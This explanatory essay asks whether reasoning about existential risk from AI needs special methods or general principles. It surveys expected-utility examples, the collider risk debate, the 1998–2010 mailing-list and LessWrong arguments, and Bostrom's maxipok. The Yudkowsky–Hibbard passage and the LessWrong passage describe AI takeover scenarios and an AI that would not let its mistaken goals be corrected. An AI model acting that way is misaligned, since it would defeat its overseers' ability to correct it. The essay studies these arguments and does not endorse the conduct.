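# Special methods or general principles in reasoning about existential risk from AI

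## What "special methods" and "general principles" mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates, and since the late 1990s a growing number of writers have added advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These writers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and about how to reason about one. Some hold that existential risks need special methods, meaning rules of evidence, choice or safety practice made only for these risks, chiefly because nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards. Others hold that general principles are enough, meaning the rules of probability, decision theory and risk management that apply to risks of every size.

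The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for special methods in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote that such risks have features that "make ordinary risk management ineffective". Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, argued in a later chapter on cognitive biases that people make mistakes about extinction when they drop the standards of reasoning they use elsewhere. The disagreement has rarely had a single name. It appears in mailing-list threads, philosophy papers and cost-benefit studies, often as a side issue.

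### The basic terms

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but there are others. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists several that seem similarly bad, including a nuclear war after which a small population survives at subsistence level and technological civilisation never returns, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could recover from it. In an AI example from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to do so. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route, in which many smaller AI-driven harms weaken political and economic institutions until a modest shock makes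 them collapse permanently. A slow collapse might give people some warning to learn from, which a sudden one might not.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Credences depend on what a person knows, so a reasonable person can have a credence above zero in something that later turns out to be impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

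The expected utility of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Carrying the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, calculating expected utility for catastrophes requires saying how much worse extinction is than a terrible epidemic, not just that it is worse.

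The remaining terms come from forecasting. Collins recounts in *The outside view* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, while writing a textbook with a team, asked an expert on the team how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Those other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case. The 40 percent is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from such a record. Taking the inside view means forecasting from a model of how the particular case works, here the team's own plan and its progress so far. The expert had done this moments earlier, when he gave a far shorter estimate, in line with his colleagues'. The team finished eight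 years later, by Kahneman's own account in the McKinsey Quarterly.

The outside view did well there because the class was easy to choose, which is often not the case. An aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own model and the class of its airline's fleet, and the crash rate may differ in each. Advanced AI could be classed with new technologies, new weapons or new competitors for control of the planet, and the records of those classes support different conclusions about its risk.

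### Evidence, choice and safety practice

Part of the confusion in the dispute comes from the word "risk". Kasirzadeh separates four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and the probability multiplied by the consequences. Someone who says that "the risk from AI is different" could mean any of these, and the reply will depend on which one they mean.

Reasoning about existential risk from AI involves questions of evidence (how people should judge the probability of a catastrophe), choice (how they should choose given that probability) and safety practice (how the people who run a dangerous project should build it, test it and decide when to stop). A person can favour special methods for one of these and rely on general principles for the others. On evidence, for example, Bostrom tells his readers to use their best current subjective estimate, as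 they would for any other risk. But he criticises habits of managing risk that he thinks people formed by trial and error on disasters that left survivors.

On each question, the claim that existential risks need special methods has a strong form, that the usual rules are false for these risks, and a weak form, that the rules hold but the usual tools fail.

The weak and strong claims differ over evidence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction that way. On the weak claim, the laws of probability still govern how evidence should change a credence, but the evidence has to come from other sources, such as physical theory, near misses, or scenarios that experts have worked through. Kasirzadeh comes close to this view when she grants that numerical estimates have their uses but warns that data on unprecedented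 risks are scarce and unreliable. On the strong claim, the rules of evidence themselves should be different. Such rules could favor either side. One might require an argument for doom to meet a standard of proof that nobody would demand of a warning about a bridge, while another might require everyone to treat a story of extinction as likely until somebody refutes it.

A strong special rule for choice would ban any project with any chance of ending humanity, whatever its benefits. The weak claim is that expected utility still applies but the usual inputs are flawed. For instance, economists usually price a risk of death by what people pay for a small cut in their own risk, and it is far from obvious that this price is any guide to valuing the risk of everyone dying.

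One argument for the strong claim is that humanity can go extinct only once. A traditional reason to maximise expected utility is that the average result over many similar gambles will very probably be close to the expected value, and this reason does not apply to a gamble that cannot be repeated. This is a fair objection to that defence of expected utility, but it does not single out existential risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection using the choice of a career or a spouse, which people also face only a few times. The other main defence of expected utility rests on axioms about consistent preferences and does not rely on repetition, though the axioms also have critics.

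A rule can depart from standard decision theory without being a special method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, divides the standard theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. Each rival rejects or extends at least one of these. Someone who rounds very small probabilities down to zero rejects the standard combining rule. If he does so for lottery tickets and asteroids alike, he has adopted a different general principle. His rule becomes a special method only if he reserves it for cases in which humanity is at stake.

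In safety practice, engineers ordinarily build something, watch it fail, find out why and build it better. According to the weak claim, they should keep doing this but must learn from failures small enough to survive. According to the strong claim, engineers can't learn anything reliable about unsurvivable failures from survivable ones, so the developers of a dangerous system must prove it is safe before they start.

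### One chance in a thousand

Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise harms nobody. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8 million expected deaths. An economist, a physicist, a philosopher and an engineer look at this figure.

The case is less artificial than it sounds. Around 2000, physicists argued over whether a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a hypothetical form of matter that would go on to consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a safe and stringent bound. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. No government, he argued, would have authorised a collider that was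 certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN that had looked into the danger, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. (The 120 is a ceiling. As Kent himself stressed, the true risk may well have been zero, whereas the 1 in 1,000 in the example is meant as an estimate.)

The economist accepts the sum and treats the project as about as bad as one that would certainly kill 8 million people. If the project would also prevent 20 million deaths, she concludes that it should go ahead. She may reconsider the 8 billion, however, because it leaves out everyone not yet born. Kent's deliberately crude estimate for them assumes 10 billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years the Earth has left, which gives 10<sup>17</sup> lives. On that count, a 1 in 1,000 chance means an expected loss of 10<sup>14</sup>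 lives, which is over ten million times the original figure and far more than the 20 million saved. She uses only general principles in both calculations.

The physicist rejects the probability of 1 in 1,000 and asks where it came from. He is thinking of Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who reportedly said that he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation in the Los Alamos report on the danger. He asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, who replied through an intermediary that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, and that Compton's number was made up and "far, far too large". Bethe's two remarks are in slight tension, since calling the number too large implies that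 a smaller one would be better.

The physicist has to decide which of the two he means. If he thinks the right number is 1 in a billion, expected deaths fall to 8, and he and the economist share a method but disagree about the facts. If he thinks there is no right number, he needs some other way to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one option, which is to allow a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected utility in that range. With a range from zero to 1 in 1,000, that rule again gives 8 million expected deaths, so refusing to pick a number doesn't by itself show that the project is acceptable.

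The philosopher grants the probability and rejects the multiplication. She points out that nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000, and she objects to describing the project as if it killed 8 million people. She could round the small chance down to zero, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, but 1 in 1,000 is a poor candidate for rounding. British guidelines on nuclear waste sites, which Kent used for comparison, required operators to keep the risk to the most exposed people under 1 in 100,000 a year and to go on reducing it until it was under 1 in a million. She could also give the small chance more weight than the multiplication does. Kent thought that a rational community is averse to risk, and that a death toll of N is at least N times as bad as one death, which would make a small chance of losing everybody at least as bad as the certain loss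 of the expected number. Rejecting the multiplication may therefore make the danger look larger, although people who dislike it often assume the opposite.

The engineer wants to know what safety testing could show. Establishing from repeated trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that something fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a failure means extinction and the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, humanity has about a 5 percent chance of surviving that many runs. The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of components, smaller versions or better theory. For the collider, Kent proposed further theoretical work, perhaps with cautious experiments to check the new physics before the full run. The engineer then needs to find out whether a small version behaves like the large one. An engineer who thinks it sometimes does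 will accept the weak claim about safety practice, and one who thinks it never reliably does will accept the strong claim.

### Method and alarm

Whether someone uses special methods or general principles does not determine whether they are alarmed about AI. Kent used general principles throughout and arrived at a very demanding standard. He took the British limit of about one in a million a year for an event that might kill about five people, scaled it up to the world's population, and concluded that a risk of global catastrophe should be well below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. An AI developer would struggle to show that any ambitious project met that standard. Someone else can apply the same principles to AI and not be alarmed, because she bases her estimate of the risk on earlier technologies, none of which has ended humanity, and expects large benefits.

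Special methods can also support either side. A flat ban on any chance of extinction would stop a great deal of AI research. But a person who says that extinction is too speculative for probabilities to count, and who would never say this of an untested drug, is also asking for a special rule, and that rule lets the research continue. De Rújula's use of "absurd" may be another example. If he would have accepted the same multiplication for a dam or a chemical plant, he was making an exception for the largest possible loss, and the exception favoured running the experiment.

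## The argument on the transhumanist and AGI mailing lists, 1998 to 2010

Much of the early argument about AI and existential risk took place by email. The Extropians list brought together transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Yudkowsky founded SL4, a smaller list for discussing superhuman AI and similarly radical technologies. The AGI list served people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) describes SIAI as a non-profit that studies AGI safety.

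### Prediction beyond human intelligence

In September 1998, members of the Extropians list spent two weeks discussing the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used this word for the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, after which he expected progress to become much harder to understand. The economist Robin Hanson later put fifteen of the messages on his website. In them, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) mostly argue about whether anyone can predict how fast change will come and what superhuman minds would do, and they barely mention extinction. If nobody can predict these things, the usual ways of judging the probability of an AI catastrophe are doubtful too.

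Vinge made a fairly modest claim. In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, he wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it led to would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He then ranked possible futures by likelihood, while admitting it was foolish to bet. He ranked a version of "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence, as most likely, followed by no singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. So Vinge was willing to use probabilities for how the change might arrive, even though he doubted that people could understand much of what came after it.

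Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, questioned the popular comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. Insects understand nothing about us, but their instincts work as a rough model of the world, and Finney pointed out that this model often succeeds. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive among humans. He thought people might likewise predict a few simple things about much smarter beings, perhaps from principles of selection and evolution of the sort Hanson used. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction fails completely, but it is less reassuring about danger, since butterflies evolved among large animals for millions of years and still have no defence against a new pesticide.

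Hanson wanted to test claims about the singularity against the past. He read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much acceleration in progress. Finney suggested that computers might matter only once their total power exceeded that of human brains. Hanson replied that even then, growth at existing rates would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

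Hanson judged Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth the closest to coherent of those he could find. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

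Hanson objected on 18 September that humanity had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He added that nobody would expect to halve it by doubling the number of computer researchers next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration, and agreed that it didn't describe a plausible situation. He kept its main point, that the pace of past human progress no longer applies once technology can improve intelligence. Another member, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw no reason why more automation should make growth explosive when it had so far been exponential.

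Hanson's evidence came entirely from a period in which unimproved human brains did the research, so it is better evidence about adding researchers than about making them smarter. But Yudkowsky had little evidence of his own. He wrote that, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. The reason he gave was that he personally thought he could do it. This is the inside view with almost nothing to check it against. He seems to have been aware of the general problem, because the same day he posted a biblical parody of the debate in which each expert "placed confidence in their own field above all others".

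### Precaution and its costs

People on the lists also argued about how to handle technologies that might be dangerous. In 2004 Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute and had joined Hanson in disputing Vinge's timing, proposed the proactionary principle as a reply to the precautionary principle. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require developers to show that a new technology is safe before anyone uses it. More objected that this counts the harms of going ahead and ignores the harms of holding back. He wanted people to judge risks by the available science and not by public alarm, to weigh the benefits lost to any restriction, to keep restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, and to protect the freedom to experiment.

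Supporters of each principle also apply it to pesticides and medicines, so neither is a special method. But More's advice is harder to follow when extinction is possible. If restrictions should be proportionate to the harm, even a small chance of killing everyone could justify a very strict rule, which would limit the freedom to experiment. The case for that freedom also assumes that people will survive to learn from failed experiments.

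### One failed system or a whole class of designs

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, told SL4, the AGI list and several transhumanist lists that he had drafted two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. One was about cognitive biases and the other about AI. (Hanson's reply that month belongs to a separate dispute, over how much earlier technologies can teach us about AI.)

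Yudkowsky's AI chapter criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky compared this with a story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with Hibbard's motive might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

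Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected the next day that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He wrote that a superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as people do, so it would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy human. He also asked Yudkowsky to address his own newer design from 2004, in which the machine keeps revising its idea of human happiness according to whether people agree with it.

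In a 6 June message under the same subject line, Yudkowsky answered that the Army story illustrated "a general problem" with learning from labelled examples. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong lesson from the same photographs, and complained that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoided the problem. He added that the mistake might go uncorrected because a young AI cannot cover the galaxy in smiling faces. Its trainers therefore cannot mark that outcome as wrong until the AI is powerful enough to produce it, and by then their disapproval comes too late.

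On 7 June Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and called for a general demonstration rather than examples. Failing that, he wanted Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, in which the AI would recognise human emotions as accurately as people do. The AI would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people, and would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing merely by increasing their number.

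Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness. He argued that any program can check whether two pictures are identical, but the pictures alone do not determine how to sort them into the groups a programmer has in mind. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". The new items it must then classify include two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. A rule that marks only the human smiles "plus" and a rule that marks all five "plus" both fit the training examples perfectly. More computing power does not help, because nothing in the examples favours either rule.

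Hibbard responded on 15 June that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a way of stating a problem and covers many possible algorithms. He counted the human brain among them, so he thought Yudkowsky could not condemn the whole approach by pointing to a primitive network. He added that humans agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for matching their judgement would learn to agree with them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) summarised his objection by accusing Yudkowsky of imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a face from a drawing.

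That last charge misses Yudkowsky's distinction. A machine could tell a face from a drawing and still have a goal that treats them alike. But Hibbard was right that the example with fifteen pictures shows only that such a machine can go wrong. To show that it will, Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect learning systems to settle on the wrong rule. People also learn words from a limited number of examples, and they mostly agree on what the words mean. Yudkowsky could answer that people's similar brains supply the information missing from the examples, and that an AI might lack that information. Neither man had evidence about how a highly capable learning system would generalise.

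"General" means something different here than it does in "general principles". Yudkowsky was claiming that a fault affects a whole class of machines. His argument about the pictures uses only ordinary reasoning and would apply equally well to a machine that sorts fruit. The AI case differs in the claim that nobody will be able to correct the mistake afterwards. Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed over who had to prove what. Yudkowsky wanted an algorithm free of the fault, while Hibbard wanted proof that every algorithm had it. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could offer.

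### Biased forecasters and "superlative" technology

Yudkowsky's other chapter used psychological experiments to warn that people misjudge large risks. Richard Loosemore, who also worked on AGI, reposted a reply to one part of it on 26 August 2006 (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). He thought some of the experiments showed less irrationality than Yudkowsky supposed. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85 percent of them rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Loosemore argued that in ordinary conversation people would take "bank teller" here to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make the students' answer reasonable.

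Loosemore had more trouble with an experiment in which two groups each saw one question. One group gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than the other gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. He suggested that the second group never thought of earthquakes, while the first took it for granted that the earthquake would cause a flood and mainly judged how likely the earthquake was. He admitted that he hadn't tested this. Even if he was right, the two estimates taken together would still be wrong, and forecasters could easily make the same mistake about AI. A vivid story can suggest a cause that nobody had considered and also make a doubtful step in the story look certain.

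Loosemore's wider point is more convincing. If a futurist's prediction requires several things to happen, critics should multiply the probabilities and expect a small result. But sometimes a futurist gives several partly independent reasons for the same conclusion, and then multiplying their probabilities is a mistake. If a conclusion requires four steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given the ones before, its probability is only 0.24. If four independent routes could each lead to the same outcome with a probability of 0.24, the probability that at least one does is about 0.67. Critics need to know which kind of argument about AI they are reading before they say it commits the conjunction fallacy.

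Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at Berkeley, distrusted how futurists talked. He called it "superlative", meaning that they turned practical questions about medicine and computing into stories of immortality and godlike machines. In October 2007, an anonymous reader called Utilitarian commented on his post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), setting out Carrico's position as he understood it and answering it point by point. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality was radically unlikely and that transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scientific doubts. But he didn't think that a resemblance to religion could show whether a machine might rapidly improve itself, and wrote that people had to examine the substance to judge that.

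Another commenter, jimf, replied that believers inside the movement could not examine it impartially. He thought talk of existential risk based on "extremely, extremely dubious" projections invited fanaticism. He quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true, and to hold back if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Utilitarian answered that this would rule out nearly all political action, because one person's chance of changing a policy is far closer to 1 in 100,000 than to one half. Russell's advice is also hard to use against people who worry about AI, because it seems to apply to building a superintelligence at least as much as to warning about one.

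When Utilitarian asked what "extremely, extremely" meant as a number, jimf said that a number would give a false sense of precision. He then described a 2004 SL4 post in which, as he remembered it, a man blamed himself for nearly destroying the world by trying to program an AI over Christmas. If Utilitarian wanted a number for that, jimf said, it was "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed that the chance was close to zero, though he put it higher for a serious, well-staffed project. So jimf did have a probability in mind, as Bethe seems to have had for the atomic bomb.

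Criticism like Carrico's is a reason to trust futurists' testimony less. This matters a good deal when their testimony is most of the evidence, but much less when outsiders can check the argument, as they can with the one about smiling faces. Yudkowsky's forecast of a singularity depended mostly on testimony, because he based it on confidence in his own abilities.

### Possible and likely

Ben Goertzel, who led the AGI company Novamente, had held the title of Director of Research at SIAI and had received early funding from it for his OpenCog project. On 29 October 2010 he published a criticism of SIAI, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried. He criticized the view, which he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design for provable safety is highly likely to end the human race. He was writing partly because supporters of the idea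 had filled the comments on his blog. One had told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He could not find a clear argument that AGI probably would wipe out humanity, so he put one together himself from four claims. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. The second was that human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something hostile. The third was that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once machines reach a certain level, and the fourth was that a takeoff starting from a machine without proven safety would very probably end badly. Goertzel found the first claim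 reasonably plausible, but he thought human values were fairly robust, having already changed a great deal over time. He also expected a gradual path to human-level AGI, with a hard takeoff very unlikely before then, and had no strong view on how a takeoff would turn out.

This is an objection from general principles, and it applies to the flat demand for certainty that Goertzel had met in his comments. It applies less clearly to someone who wants to stop because they think the risk is 5 percent, since an unlikely danger can still be worth avoiding. Goertzel gave no probability of his own to show whether the danger was small enough to accept.

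Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics and thinking, develop a theory from the results, and then decide whether to continue or pause. This is ordinary engineering practice. He recognised that believers in the Scary Idea would reject it because they feared that one of the early systems might itself take off. The choice between his method and theirs therefore depends largely on how much warning the early systems would give.

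He also used More's reasoning about the harm of holding back. Advanced AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other technologies, so he joked that not building it because of speculative dangers was like killing his grandmother.

### The request for numbers

Members of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded, took up the argument in a long thread, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). One member defended the institute with a base rate from ordinary software, arguing that untested software almost always has bugs, so an AGI that nobody has tested for whether it would kill everyone probably has bugs in that respect too. When another member suggested that the machine might find and repair its own bugs, the reply was that it would not want to repair a mistake in its goals. A third commenter thought that too much rigour could also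 be dangerous, because a careful project might take so long that a careless one finished first.

A LessWrong member writing as XiXiDu had already asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), how an outsider was supposed to judge the institute's warnings. On 1 November he followed this with *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). He wanted SIAI, or anyone else convinced of the Scary Idea, to state mathematically the decision procedure that had led them to make friendly AI their top priority, and to give their probabilities and explain how they had reached them. His model was an analysis by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok of whether to pay for asteroid defence. In the comments he said the numbers didn't have to survive peer review. He wanted formulas that would let readers use their own estimates to compare AI with other existential risks.

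Some commenters thought a formal version of the argument would achieve little, because the only available inputs were guesses. They were right about the inputs, but a formula would have let readers see which guess they were disagreeing about. A few members in southern California had begun a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an AI disaster. Goertzel predicted that formalizing the argument would leave the probability so uncertain that it supported neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. Another commenter thought the case for alarm was already strong, because there were a great many ways for AI to go wrong and very few for it to go right. This commenter compared avoiding disaster by chance to hitting a golf ball in a random direction from a random place on Earth and getting a hole in one. That argument relies on there being many routes to disaster, whereas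 Goertzel had reconstructed a chain of steps. As Loosemore's distinction suggests, people who pictured the argument in these two ways could easily arrive at very different probabilities. The golf comparison also assumes that developers aim at random, which is close to what Hibbard and Goertzel denied.

Members of the *Ben Goertzel* thread also asked whether uncertainty is itself a reason for more caution. One cited the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that doubts about our models of climate change justify spending more to prevent a catastrophe, but sided with his critic Jim Manzi. Manzi thought that by this logic a person who knew nothing should spend everything on whichever risk she understood least. The commenter wanted to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way for AI, as for asteroids. Another member doubted that anyone at SIAI argued from uncertainty. As he understood it, they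 claimed to have good reasons to think that friendly AI is hard to build. If so, SIAI's case depended on a disputed estimate and did not need a special method.

By the end of 2010, Goertzel and the institute's supporters agreed that AGI could destroy humanity and that its safety deserved serious work. They still disagreed about how likely the disaster was and whether experiments on early systems would reveal the danger or cause it. One commenter in the thread had waited for someone to produce a proper statement of the argument for the Scary Idea, and concluded that there wasn't one. He noticed people retreating to the more defensible position that even an unlikely catastrophe matters if it would be devastating enough. Someone replied that this position means nothing without a probability, since anyone can invent a trillion scary possibilities.

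Even with a probability, the calculation has to include the deaths that would occur during a delay as well as those risked by going ahead. With the population of 2010, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone came to nearly 7 million expected deaths. But about 150,000 people die every day, and one commenter counted those deaths against delay. If advanced AI would prevent all of them, which is a very generous assumption, a delay of about a month and a half would result in as many deaths as the 0.1 percent risk. A five-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 4 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction. Either way, they need an estimate of how much safer the delay would make AI, and XiXiDu had been asking for numbers of that kind.

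## The case that existential risks need methods of their own

Bostrom argued that existential risks need special methods. People's habits for dealing with risk come from recurring dangers such as wild animals, poisonous food, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. Bostrom thought there had probably been no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the very rare asteroid or comet, so neither evolution nor culture had prepared anyone to deal with one. He gave four reasons why the old habits would not be enough.

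### Bostrom's four reasons

The most influential of the four arguments is that trial and error cannot work when nobody survives the error. People therefore have to foresee new kinds of threat and act in advance to prevent them, which Bostrom expected to require moral as well as economic sacrifices. Later writers turned this into the claim that alignment, the work of giving an AI system goals and behaviour that people can accept, must succeed on the first critical try.

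The argument rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but people can learn from smaller events of the same kind. Bostrom accepted this in a footnote about meteors, where small impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. He thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. Goertzel assumed that AI would provide one when he planned to experiment on artificial toddlers.

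Bostrom's next reason concerns institutions and attitudes. People have never witnessed an existential disaster, so they may find it hard to take one seriously, and their fear is probably a poor guide to the size of the threat. He also suspected that fiction distorts their judgement. Films often show heroes defeating robot warriors but hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, because that would be dull to watch, and viewers may come to think sudden extinction is far-fetched. This bias could make people too relaxed about AI, but it could also lead them to overestimate the chance of a dramatic robot uprising.

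He also pointed out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world. A country that receives 5 percent of the benefit gains only $50 billion, so it has no selfish reason to pay for the measure alone.

Bostrom concluded from this that countries should, as a last resort, use force to prevent an existential catastrophe, even against a country that has attacked nobody. He imagined a laboratory that has just learned to build objects atom by atom, at a time when self-replicating weapons are much easier to make than defences against them. Other laboratories will soon catch up. If some countries refuse to accept controls, he thought the rest should press them to join before using force. He limited force to cases where doing nothing would probably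 lead to an existential catastrophe, and said that it should be no greater than necessary. He argued against waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe.

This is one of the places where treating existential risks differently would matter most in practice. It relies heavily on a probability that governments would have to estimate without precedent. If several governments each make their own estimate, the most alarmed one may start a war over a danger that does not exist.

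His last reason is that an existential disaster also harms future generations. How much this adds depends on whether people discount future benefits, and by how much.

### Maxipok

Bostrom turned these concerns into a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any without an existential disaster. He offered it to people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes his 2013 version, which has nearly the same wording and applies to people "pursuing the impartial good".

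Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb because people have moral aims besides preventing existential disaster. He wanted it to help them set priorities. Someone who protects humanity from a remote danger sees no grateful beneficiaries, so people tend to put their effort into projects that feel better but achieve less.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can remove every existential risk, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do. Bostrom's example was a change in the structure of empty space that began in a distant galaxy long ago and could reach Earth at any moment. If extinction is coming anyway, the best act is to enjoy the time left, so Bostrom joked that maximin implies everyone should start partying, whereas under maxipok people should try to make extinction less likely.

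*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which maxipok leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would be permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. If survival without the world government is worth 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Governments that followed maxipok would still accept the world government, because it gives the higher chance of avoiding an existential disaster.

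The article separates the two effects with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. An act that changes these from *P*<sub>b</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> to *P*<sub>x</sub> and *K*<sub>x</sub> changes expected value by

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

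For the world government this is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Maxipok counts only the first term. It would be a safe guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then no act could change the second term by much. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether they do. For example, an immortal dictator who controlled the world could make it almost anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what he wanted.

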